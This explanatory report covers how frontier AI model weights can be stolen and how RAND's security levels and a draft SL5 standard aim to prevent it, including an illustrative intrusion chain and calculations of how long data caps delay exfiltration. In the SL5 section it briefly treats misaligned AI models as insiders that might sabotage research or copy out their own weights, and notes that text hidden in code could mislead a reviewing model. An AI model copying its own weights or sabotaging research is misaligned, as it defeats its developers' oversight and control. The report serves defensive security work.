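# Protecting frontier AI model weights against nation-state attackers: the RAND security levels and what SL5 requires

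## What model weights are and how they can be stolen

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a large language model starts with a fixed arrangement of mathematical operations, called the architecture, and fills it with arbitrary numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's predictions, and the finished set goes into a file. Anyone who copies that file has most of what the developer paid for. The main reference point for weight security, which aims to prevent such copying, is a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. The study examined how attackers could steal the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day) and set out five levels of security against them. The highest level, SL5, describes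 a system that could probably withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

A basic reason to guard a model's weights is that training a model costs far more than generating text with it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, but less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) with a trained model. By December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, put the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions.

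A thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off customers, but it can't do either once a copy is running on someone else's machines. The refusals that developers train into a model aren't much of an obstacle, because anyone with the weights can train them away, as Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Models age quickly, and the developer may have a better one within months. Nevo granted that this matters if the worry is a race between countries, though even then a theft might gain the thief years. It matters much less if the worry is misuse, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after its successor comes out.

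### How large the file is and where copies exist

The size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the storage each one takes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally don't disclose their parameter counts. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports outside estimates from hundreds of billions to a few trillion. These are rough, and estimates for GPT-4 alone range from about 0.4 trillion to 1.8 trillion. The numbers are more reliable for open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for anyone to download. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, and the published files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

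A model of this size is too large for the memory of any single chip, so operators split its weights across several accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs. A host, which is an ordinary computer with its own processor and operating system, manages the accelerators and feeds them data.

A company that uses a model heavily has many copies of it. Xu and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, in 60 days takes roughly 18,500 Nvidia H100 accelerators. They arrange these in 145 groups of 128, each running one complete copy. The training machines also hold intermediate values that the finished model does not need, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with two for the finished model. Once the model is in service, each group of machines that answers customers' requests (16 H100s in Meta's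 deployment) also holds a full copy, and the operator adds groups as demand grows. Researchers load further copies to test, compress or retrain the model, often on machines with weaker protection, and RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data among the ways attackers can gain access.

Some copies leave the company when a developer lets customers run a model on their own premises. The two early leaks of prominent models both involved copies that the developer had shared with outsiders. In 2023 someone published the weights of LLaMA, which Meta was giving to almost anyone who asked and meant to release anyway. In 2024 an employee at one of the French company Mistral's customers anonymously uploaded Miqu, a model Mistral had been sharing quite openly with its clients.

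Little is publicly known about theft of model weights by states. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the same Financial Times report, noted that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. This is weak reassurance because, according to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also knew of mostly unpublicized attacks by highly resourced states.

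### What a thief needs to run a stolen model

Besides the weights, a thief needs accelerators and the architecture. The hardware for one copy is modest by the standards of a state or a large company. vLLM is a free program for serving language models, and its team's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the easiest way to run Kimi K3 is on a single server with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators, where the model "can barely fit". It needs at least 16 accelerators of the previous generation, the B200. A small team with one harmful project may need only one B300 server, but a thief who wants to offer the model to millions of users needs about as much hardware as the developer does.

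A model's architecture is less of an obstacle to a thief than it seems. Kimi K3 has an unusual design, and the vLLM team had to write a lot of new code to run it efficiently, with some components coming from Moonshot, its developer. Someone who steals a closed model gets no such help, but RAND thinks it may be possible to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. More simply, an intruder who can copy terabytes of weights from the machines that serve a model can probably also copy the program that runs it, which is tiny by comparison and stored on the same machines.

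### Why weights are easier to defend than ideas

RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than an AI company's other secrets, which include its architectures, its training data and the methods that make training efficient. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often come from public sources. Research ideas are also hard to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that they are scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak one.

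Weights are a single kind of digital object, and nobody can memorise a terabyte of data or pass it on in conversation. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls them "uniquely defensible" for this reason and adds that their size makes them harder to send out unnoticed.

A second advantage is that most people who use a model never need to read its weights. A company can give customers answers and testers measurements through an interface that has no command for copying the weights. This matters because every person with full read access adds risk. Nevo gave the example of 50 employees, each of whom the company trusts with 98% confidence not to leak. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

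### An illustrative theft

RAND catalogued 38 ways attackers might gain access to model weights. The example below follows one common pattern that Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris, with some details added.

The attacker begins by sending an employee a message with a link to a page that runs the attacker's code on the employee's laptop. A browser should prevent this, and a fully updated one will block known attacks, so the attacker has found or bought a zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix and is unknown to the vendor and the wider security community. Better-built software could stop the theft at this point, as could a laptop that keeps a compromised browser from reaching anything valuable.

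The attacker then moves from the laptop through the company's network, which is called lateral movement. He uses the employee's passwords and permissions where they are enough, and exploits further flaws where they are not, until he reaches the servers that handle the weights. Strict separation between office machines and those servers would slow him down. The strictest form is an air gap, in which the protected network has no connection to any other. Attackers have crossed air gaps, for instance with an infected USB stick that somebody plugs in. A developer also cannot simply air-gap a model that must answer customers around the clock.

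Encryption at rest makes the weight file on a disk unreadable without a key, and encryption in transit does the same for data moving between machines. Neither protects the weights while they are in use, because accelerators have to calculate with the decrypted numbers. Usually, the host machine reads the encrypted file, decrypts it and passes the weights to the accelerators. An intruder who controls the host's operating system can read the weights as they pass through its memory.

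The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that has to work correctly for the weights to stay secret. On an ordinary host, it includes the operating system, the accelerator drivers, the firmware (the low-level software built into each device) and the chips themselves. One bad flaw in any of them may be enough to expose the weights. In 2024, Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" by the standards of other software. He mentioned mostly unaudited GPU firmware and training tools with enormous chains of dependencies, some of which carry a warning in their documentation against use in a secure environment.

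Encryption in use, usually called confidential computing, aims to remove the host from the trusted computing base (TCB). The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Before anyone releases the decryption key, the chip must produce a remote attestation, a signed statement identifying the chip and the code it has loaded. If all of this works, an attacker who controls the host sees only encrypted data.

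The attacker would then need a flaw in the TEE or a side channel, which is information that leaks through the physical effects of a computation. Nevo's example was an older attack on RSA, a widely used encryption method. A chip running RSA uses different amounts of electricity for multiplications and squarings, so someone who records its power use can work out the secret number from the pattern. Side channels leak slowly, but the attacker only needs to extract the encryption key, which is typically a few dozen bytes long, rather than terabytes of weights. With the key, he can decrypt a copy of the weights taken from an ordinary disk. IAPS judges that present AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such measurements, and that proprietary designs make it hard for independent researchers to check.

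The last step is to get the copy out. IAPS distinguishes three routes: the data centre's main network, the separate management network that staff use to control the machines, and covert channels. The file's size helps the defender, but less so the longer the attacker can take. Sending Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and two weeks at a hundredth of that speed. A company that monitors or caps outgoing traffic has a fair chance of catching either transfer, but a more patient intruder is harder to catch. The Russian group behind the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and reached several US government departments, had some 14 months of undetected access to its victims. Sending the same file over 14 months would require only about 340 kilobits per second, roughly the rate of a high-quality music stream.

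Insiders have legitimate access, so they can skip much of this sequence. Bribery, blackmail or ideology may lead an employee who already works on the right servers to steal the weights, and 1.56 terabytes fit on a portable drive. Defences at the network's edge do little against such a person, so a developer needs other defences too.

### Distillation and sabotage

A rival can also benefit from a model without accessing its weights file. In distillation, the rival sends many questions to the developer's public service and trains its own model on the answers. In July 2026, White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, which added that Moonshot had not publicly responded. RAND includes distillation among its attack vectors because its study covers mimicking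 a model as well as copying it. It also lists model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights.

Distillation produces an imitation of the model. The distiller has to supply a model and computing power of its own, and the imitation can pick up only what the original's answers reveal. Someone who steals the weights has the original itself, including any abilities that the developer withholds from customers, and may take a model that the developer has never released. Distillation also requires different defences, because encrypted disks and separated networks do not stop someone who asks questions as a paying customer. This bears on whether the strictest weight security is worth the expense.

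Sabotage is an attack on a model's integrity, in which the attacker wants to change or break the model rather than copy it. RAND set it aside as a separate problem, but IAPS treats it alongside theft because adversaries may want to disable or corrupt AI systems that armies, industry or infrastructure depend on. A saboteur needs to write data, perhaps only a little, for instance by slipping doctored examples into the training data or altering the stored file. A cap on outgoing traffic does not stop him, because he does not have to read the weights and move terabytes out as a thief does. A company that notices the tampering can go back to an earlier clean copy, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

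## The five RAND security levels and the draft SL5 standard

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who wants to steal them. Multifactor login and prompt software updates will stop most amateurs, but a large intelligence service can get around both. RAND therefore defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it can hold out against the matching class of attacker. For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a system would probably need to reach it.

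### How RAND built the benchmarks

Most of the evidence came from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government information security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts with experience at frontier developers, and two insider threat specialists. RAND's researchers also used academic papers, official guidance and press reports of known attacks.

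This work produced the 38 attack vectors. Each is a single technique, and a real theft would combine several. The researchers included a technique if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, or if several experts vouched for uses that had never become public. They also accepted some techniques, several of them AI-specific, because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely.

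Four of the nine categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes to data (such as wiretaps and side channels), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and the recruitment or blackmail of people. Some techniques use cheap tools, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Others are available to very few organisations besides states. In Operation Rubicon, for example, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the encryption device maker Crypto AG and weakened the encryption in its products.

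The experts then scored how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation by the most capable attackers in the class would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. An operation counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a high score for password theft would not mean that the attacker would probably obtain the weights.

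The benchmark for each security level includes a defence against every technique on which the matching class of attackers scored above 1, and all higher levels keep that defence. Eight techniques scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so defences against them are first required at SL4 or SL5. RAND suspects that many companies have never considered these eight, because a company can ignore them and still stop ordinary criminals.

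Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used much the same method for research ideas in 2026. Their experts thought even the least capable attackers (OC1) could exploit exposed passwords or misconfigured systems, or use social engineering (tricking staff into helping), since these attacks depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They rated tampering with hardware before delivery as much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack physical access and contacts with manufacturers.

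The rule is cautious, because a score of 2 is still near the bottom of the scale. The scores are less exact than they look. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND used the "center of mass" of opinion where it could not calculate an average. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the techniques, and the researchers encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. The team then adjusted the benchmarks over several rounds of consultation to account for interactions between measures and the need for backup defences. The process relied on organised expert judgement and involved no trial attacks on a real system.

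RAND thinks the scores are more likely to be too low than too high, partly because many attacks by states never become public. Estimates of an attack's cost can also be misleading. An outsider might estimate that a way to take control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less.

### The attackers and the levels

RAND defined each class by the people, time, money and prior access behind an operation. Each row below gives the upper end of its class.

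| Class | Comparable to | Time and budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks, $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but can already reach sensitive systems |
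| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations | One year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, and one country can carry out several classes of them. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A company therefore faces an OC5 operation only if its weights are among a leading state's top targets.

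OC3 groups attackers as different as a criminal gang and a disgruntled researcher. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a similar investment, and the SL3 benchmark contains the measures needed against both. SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks for a company at that level.

The definitions of SL1 to SL4 all describe a system that "can likely thwart" the corresponding attackers, or most of their operations. The SL5 definition is weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. A company at SL5 could therefore make a reasonable case that it is secure, but that case could be wrong, and even if it were right, some operations might succeed.

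In defining the levels, RAND also assumed that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company has a much harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers against it, because that government can use police as well as hackers. The levels do not specify how much security a particular model needs, which RAND treated as a separate decision.

### What the benchmarks require

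SL1 amounts to what a company gets from modern cloud services and sensible settings, with encrypted weights, multifactor login, and software updates within about two weeks. SL2 applies the industry's best practice everywhere. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, staff log in with hardware security keys, and an outside firm tests the defences. The benchmarks are cumulative, so the three higher levels in the table below also include everything from the levels before them.

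| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching attacker | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard operations by leading states | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate setups with a few managed connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that store and run the model |
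| How staff reach them | Through interfaces that make copying hard; at most 20 people can make copies | Through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | Never alone; outside connections to the isolated network only for critical production needs |
| Limits on outgoing data | On some interfaces | On every connection, enforced in hardware | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
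| Protection on the chip | No special requirement | Confidential computing, when available | Formal verification of key hardware and stronger protection against side channels |
| Software | Critical updates within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems | Only reviewed and approved programs can run | Built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Premises | Two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines | Guards and digital systems on every route; no phones or laptops nearby | Several armed guards; frequent inspection of devices for tampering |
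| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state-level attacks | As SL4, with an active search for zero-days |
| Independent layers | Two | Four | Eight |

The main change at SL3 is that even trusted staff can no longer copy the weights freely. They can run and retrain the model, but only through interfaces that the security team has checked, under a strict limit on output, or in a room with no outside connection. Checking an interface is difficult because unsafe functions can look harmless. For example, if a function returns one weight at a time, a script can call it until it has them all. Many existing research tools fail such a check because they give full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of how a model works inside).

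At SL4, RAND's recommendations no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at points where a single failure would expose the weights. Those points need physical limits, such as a cable that can carry only so much data. The security team can also veto product decisions, and investors have to pass checks. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the software review because they depend on so much outside code.

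RAND gave two options for storing weights at SL5. A completely isolated network suits training and much of the research, but not models that serve customers over the internet. For those models, RAND proposed a variant of the hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret key on request and never releases it. The variant would hold the weights, run and fine-tune the model, and have no function that outputs the weights. RAND thought this would be far more robust than its other proposals but knew of nobody who had built one. Mainly for reasons like this, it concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

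The number of independent layers is the clearest numerical difference between the levels. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer fails. The requirement exists because a state may well have a zero-day for any given layer. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 1 in 2 and that the layers are independent. The attacker then has a 1 in 4 chance of getting through two layers, 1 in 16 for four, and 1 in 256 for eight. The attacker's real chances are probably higher, because layers often share an operating system, a chip or an administrator.

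### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts gave similar estimates for weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) and had similar views on what basic security (SL1 and SL2) should include. They disagreed over details of SL3. They also gave similar answers about conventional hacking, but differed much more over physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and spying, which academics study less and fewer attackers attempt. They especially disagreed about side channels and access to large numbers of zero-days.

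Experts disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, including OC5. Others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. If either group is right, a company that moves from SL3 to SL5 gains little against the most capable states, because it was either already safe or never will be. The SL5 benchmark is a compromise between these views, which may be one reason for its hedged definition.

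The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure them without cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said this was unnecessary, impractical or not worth it. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease this conflict. The experts had a similar disagreement about limits on outgoing data. Even some measures in the benchmarks are disputed. For example, SL3 includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when opened, but many experts consider them ineffective.

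Some of the disagreement seems to depend on people's professional backgrounds. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on protecting research ideas, some of those from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence world considered such measures essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that never became public, or they may be used to working in shielded rooms, and an outsider has little way to tell which. The study also found less disagreement about the facts than the heated tone suggested. Those who wanted strict security and those who stressed its cost generally agreed that it would be very expensive and that stopping states would require it. They disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the expense.

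Experts interviewed by RAND overwhelmingly supported two measures. The first was modern, well-built basic infrastructure, without which a security team can't monitor its systems or add stronger defences. The second was confidential computing, which they saw as the most promising next step for protecting weights, although versions for AI chips were not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

### AI-discovered flaws and the 2024 scores

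RAND's scores estimate what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. The scores for software attacks are the most likely to change, because AI models can now find flaws that used to take a skilled person weeks or months to find.

In 2024 the market price of a zero-day was between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the product it affected. These prices were important in separating the attacker classes. The cheapest zero-day would use up the whole budget of an OC2 attacker, and the most expensive would cost more than twice the budget of an OC3 group. RAND associated access to large numbers of zero-days with capable states. China, for example, requires researchers to report new flaws to the government before they tell the company that can fix them. RAND stressed that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different kind of threat from one with two. Monitoring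 software and a modest number of backup defences may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but they are little use against one with 50.

AI is weakening this separation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, concludes that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers, speeds up the development of zero-day attacks and makes attacks cheaper. It adds that AI agents can run an attack with no human involvement. It also cites a steep fall since 2018 in the average time between a flaw's public disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack. Part of that period predates capable AI models, and the draft does not estimate how much of the fall is due to AI.

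This makes the deadlines for software updates riskier, since the SL3 benchmark lets a production system run for up to a week with a critical flaw that attackers already know about. It also changes what each attacker class can do. RAND defined the classes by people and money, and ten criminals with $1 million can do more with AI than without it. If such a group can now find zero-days in large numbers, RAND's rule would move the defences against that threat from SL4 down to SL3.

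AI also makes layered defenses less effective. In the illustration above, the attacker had a 50% chance of having a flaw to exploit in each layer, and so a 0.4% chance of getting through all eight. If AI raises the chance for each layer to 80%, the chance of getting through eight layers rises to 17%, and the chance of getting through two rises from 25% to 64%. Extra layers still help, but each one reduces the attacker's chance of success by a smaller proportion.

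AI matters less for OC5, because RAND already assumed that these attackers had plenty of zero-days and knowledge years ahead of everyone else's. It also matters less for the 12 of the 38 techniques that involve physical intrusion or the recruitment and coercion of people, where being better at finding software flaws is little help. Defenders can use the same models to search their own source code before an attacker sees it, and the SL4 and SL5 benchmarks already call for a team that finds zero-days. But a company can only fix the software it controls, and it depends on vendors for much of the rest, including the firmware in its chips.

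The scores that RAND gave weaker attackers for software techniques are therefore probably too low now. A company that meets the 2024 benchmark for SL3 may no longer be able to stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not settle this in their July 2026 RAND study. They reprinted the 2024 attacker definitions unchanged and collected their main ratings around a workshop in May 2025.

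### The draft SL5 standard

RAND offered its benchmarks as guidance and said they were not a complete standard or a basis for certifying companies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to write such a standard for the highest level. Its first result is version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026.

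A small core team runs the Task Force, working with a separate group of executives and about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements list Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Being listed does not imply endorsement of the text. Clinton and at least two others listed, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, also advised RAND. Because the draft continues RAND's work with some of the same people, its agreement with the 2024 study is not independent evidence that the study was right.

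The Task Force wants frontier developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues therefore limited the first version to measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing the organisation's skills. A company can change its password rules in a week, but to get a new security feature into an AI chip, it must persuade the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed. The draft leaves out many other necessary controls, including most of those already found in high-security government systems, so a company that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still fall short of SL5. Later versions are due to map the omitted controls.

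The draft SL5 standard sets out its requirements as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay lists only what a user must add to the catalogue or change in it, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what else SL5 would require.

The attacker is the same as RAND's OC5, but Thiergart and colleagues want to protect more than RAND did, including the research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, and its outputs. They want to prevent sabotage and disruption as well as theft. They also count the AI models themselves as possible insiders, since a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. Many defences against states would also help against misaligned models, but version 0.1 of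 the standard has no measures aimed specifically at them.

The most consequential choice Thiergart and colleagues make in the draft is to treat a company close to fully automating its AI research as a primary user of the protected model. They point out that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be only a year or two from building its successor on its own. At that stage, they argue, a frontier model is more valuable for research inside the company than for sales to customers. It would also be a more tempting target, because a state that stole it could speed up its own AI development.

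This choice avoids the hardest problem in the 2024 benchmark. RAND expected models in regular service, even those that only employees use, to run on sealed devices that nobody had built. A model that does research inside the company has no outside customers, so the company can put it on an isolated network. The design does not suit a company that wants to sell the same model over the internet. Such a company would have to choose between SL5 and the revenue from that model, though it could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres, because SL5 applies only to "covered models", those that pass a capability threshold the company itself sets.

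Thiergart and colleagues divide the isolated system into two parts. The larger part, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can link several sites, including offices, through encrypted lines if every site meets the same requirements. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw or backdoor in one does not expose the traffic.

The Weight Enclaves are inside this network. Each enclave contains the weights and every system that has to read them, which means the systems used to train, fine-tune and run the model and to study its internal workings. An enclave must fit in a single building, and it contains as little software as possible. It runs only programs that the company has tested, signed and specifically approved. A physical limit on the outgoing connection is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if the other defences fail.

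Researchers work mostly outside the enclaves, in the larger network. An AI model runs inside an enclave, but the experiments it designs run in confined environments elsewhere on the network, where the code has no direct access to the weights. This separation makes the strict rules easier to work under, because experimental code changes too often for a full review each time. It also means that an attacker who breaks into the larger network can steal research but still has to get into an enclave to reach the weights.

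The other requirements cover chips that can protect the weights from the host computer, buildings modelled on the US government's rooms for handling secret intelligence, five tiers of staff checks, and the supply chain. The supply chain requirements extend to training data from outside the company, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a component that may arrive already sabotaged. They want companies to hold this data in a separate area until automated tools and people have checked it.

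The draft SL5 standard identifies several unsolved problems. No existing tool reliably detects data that a sophisticated attacker has doctored, and the draft calls for more research without assuming that it will succeed. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It also expresses doubt that any long-distance line between enclaves can be safe from a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If no line can be made safe, large transfers will have to travel on encrypted disks.

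### NIST's draft for AI data centres

The US government is working on related guidance. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, was open for public comment from July to September 2026. They found no established standards or best practices specific to the security of AI data centres, and they intend their analysis as a foundation for later guidelines. Its scope is much narrower than that of the SL5 draft because it covers only the computing environment. It leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project, although it describes threats from suppliers and insiders.

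Guo and Tomlinson start with scientific supercomputers and ask how AI data centres differ from them. They divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, management, and outside access. Much of their analysis covers ordinary weaknesses that a thief could use to reach the weights. One example is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can install new firmware, so an intruder who controls it can operate below most security software.

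They recommend checking every user and device continuously, recording queries and answers, using confidential computing, and requiring human approval for critical actions. But they do not define classes of attacker or say how much of each measure is enough, so a company could follow all of the advice and still not know whether it would stop an OC3 or OC5 attacker. The SL5 draft is much more specific about the threat, but it is only for the few companies that expect to face such an attacker.

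The two drafts also assume different kinds of data centre. Guo and Tomlinson describe a facility that serves outside customers, often shares its machines among several of them, and regularly exchanges data with other systems. They suggest capping the data rate in its access zone, the part most exposed to attack, only for some high-security sites. Thiergart and colleagues remove the connection to the outside entirely.

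They differ similarly on training that spans several sites. Guo and Tomlinson treat it as a normal response to shortages of power and space, and cite Microsoft, which links data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model almost in real time. The SL5 draft requires each Weight Enclave to stay in one building, and any data above its outgoing limit to leave on a disk. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these rules may make multi-site training infeasible. The only workaround they suggest, which they call speculative, is training in which the sites exchange results once a day by physical delivery.

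## Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data

An attacker who controls a machine that holds the weights still has to get them out of the building. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows very few routes out and puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave through the main one.

### The routes in and out

Since the SL5 Network has no outside connection, incoming data waits on separate machines for automated screening, and staff review files that the tools flag or can't process. The screening covers anything a model might read, including code, because a passage hidden in code could mislead a model that reviews it.

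A Weight Enclave runs only tested and signed programs, so Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there. A researcher can't type a command, see the result and then type the next. Anyone who wants to examine the weights has to write the whole program outside the enclave, submit it for testing and wait for the output. This slows research but removes an easy way for an insider to copy weights.

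Answers and results leave an enclave through a connection whose speed is physically limited. An intruder who controls every server inside still can't raise that limit, and it works even if nobody notices the intrusion.

The draft prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. If a company wants the same model in two places, someone has to carry the weights there on encrypted disks. RAND was stricter in 2024. In its design for an isolated network, any storage device that leaves must hold at most a hundredth of the weights, which would be about 16 GB for Kimi K3's 1.56 TB file, and several people must approve each removal. The full weights could leave only inside the sealed device, which nobody had built. The draft's rule is easier to follow, but it puts a complete copy of the model in transit, protected by encryption and an escort. For sensitive operations like this, Thiergart and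 colleagues require two people's approval, and they suggest enforcing it by splitting the key so that neither can decrypt the disk alone.

The rest of the SL5 Network can span several sites. Its links carry research code, documents and the model's answers. The two encryptors on each link work in series, so the second encrypts the first one's output. They come from different manufacturers, a practice the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the "Rule of Two". Both need certification to at least level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. The government has stronger devices for its own secrets, but an AI company could use them only with official help. Traffic from an enclave also needs physically protected cabling wherever it leaves the secure area.

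### The output limit

A cap on outgoing data determines the minimum time that a theft over the network takes:

time to steal = effective size ÷ permitted rate

effective size = number of parameters × bits kept per parameter × fraction of the parameters needed

The effective size is smaller than the file because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. RAND noted that models still work decently with 4 bits per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Many large models consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which are active for any given token. A model with 500 billion parameters fills 1 TB at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it fills 250 GB, and if a quarter of the weights is enough, the thief needs only about 62 GB.

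RAND's SL3 benchmark includes an interface that lets researchers run any code on the weights but returns only 400 KB of output an hour, or 3.5 GB a year. Stealing 62 GB at that rate would take about 18 years. RAND described the rate as "about 100 bits per second", but it is about 100 bytes per second, or nearly 900 bits. At 100 bits per second, the theft would take almost 160 years.

The same passage suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. One dishonest researcher would need more than five years to take 62 GB, but someone using all 50 accounts would need less than six weeks. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but a hacker who took over the system that manages their accounts could use every quota at once, so a cap on the total is still necessary.

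RAND's SL4 benchmark includes such a cap, with a suggested limit of 5% of the weights' size per year across all connections. If the company calculates the limit from the 1 TB file, 50 GB can leave each year, enough to steal the effective 62 GB in 15 months. If it uses the effective size instead, the limit falls to about 3 GB a year and the theft would take 20 years. RAND advised companies to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the file size, and preferably less.

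RAND's cap at SL5 is surprisingly high. It allows 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network, the same total as for the 50 colluding researchers and twelve times what SL4 would allow for a 1 TB model. This is probably because SL4 limits connections that run all day with nobody watching, while at SL5 several people have to approve each removal. The SL5 cap therefore depends on those reviewers spotting stolen weights in what looks like ordinary research data. Larger models are better protected because they take longer to remove. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has an effective size of about 350 GB on the same assumptions, which would take seven months to remove at 50 GB a month and a century at 400 KB an hour.

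Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to decide how far to limit outgoing data from the enclaves so that theft would take unacceptably long for the attacker. They give no number and list the right threshold among their open questions.

### Compression of stolen weights

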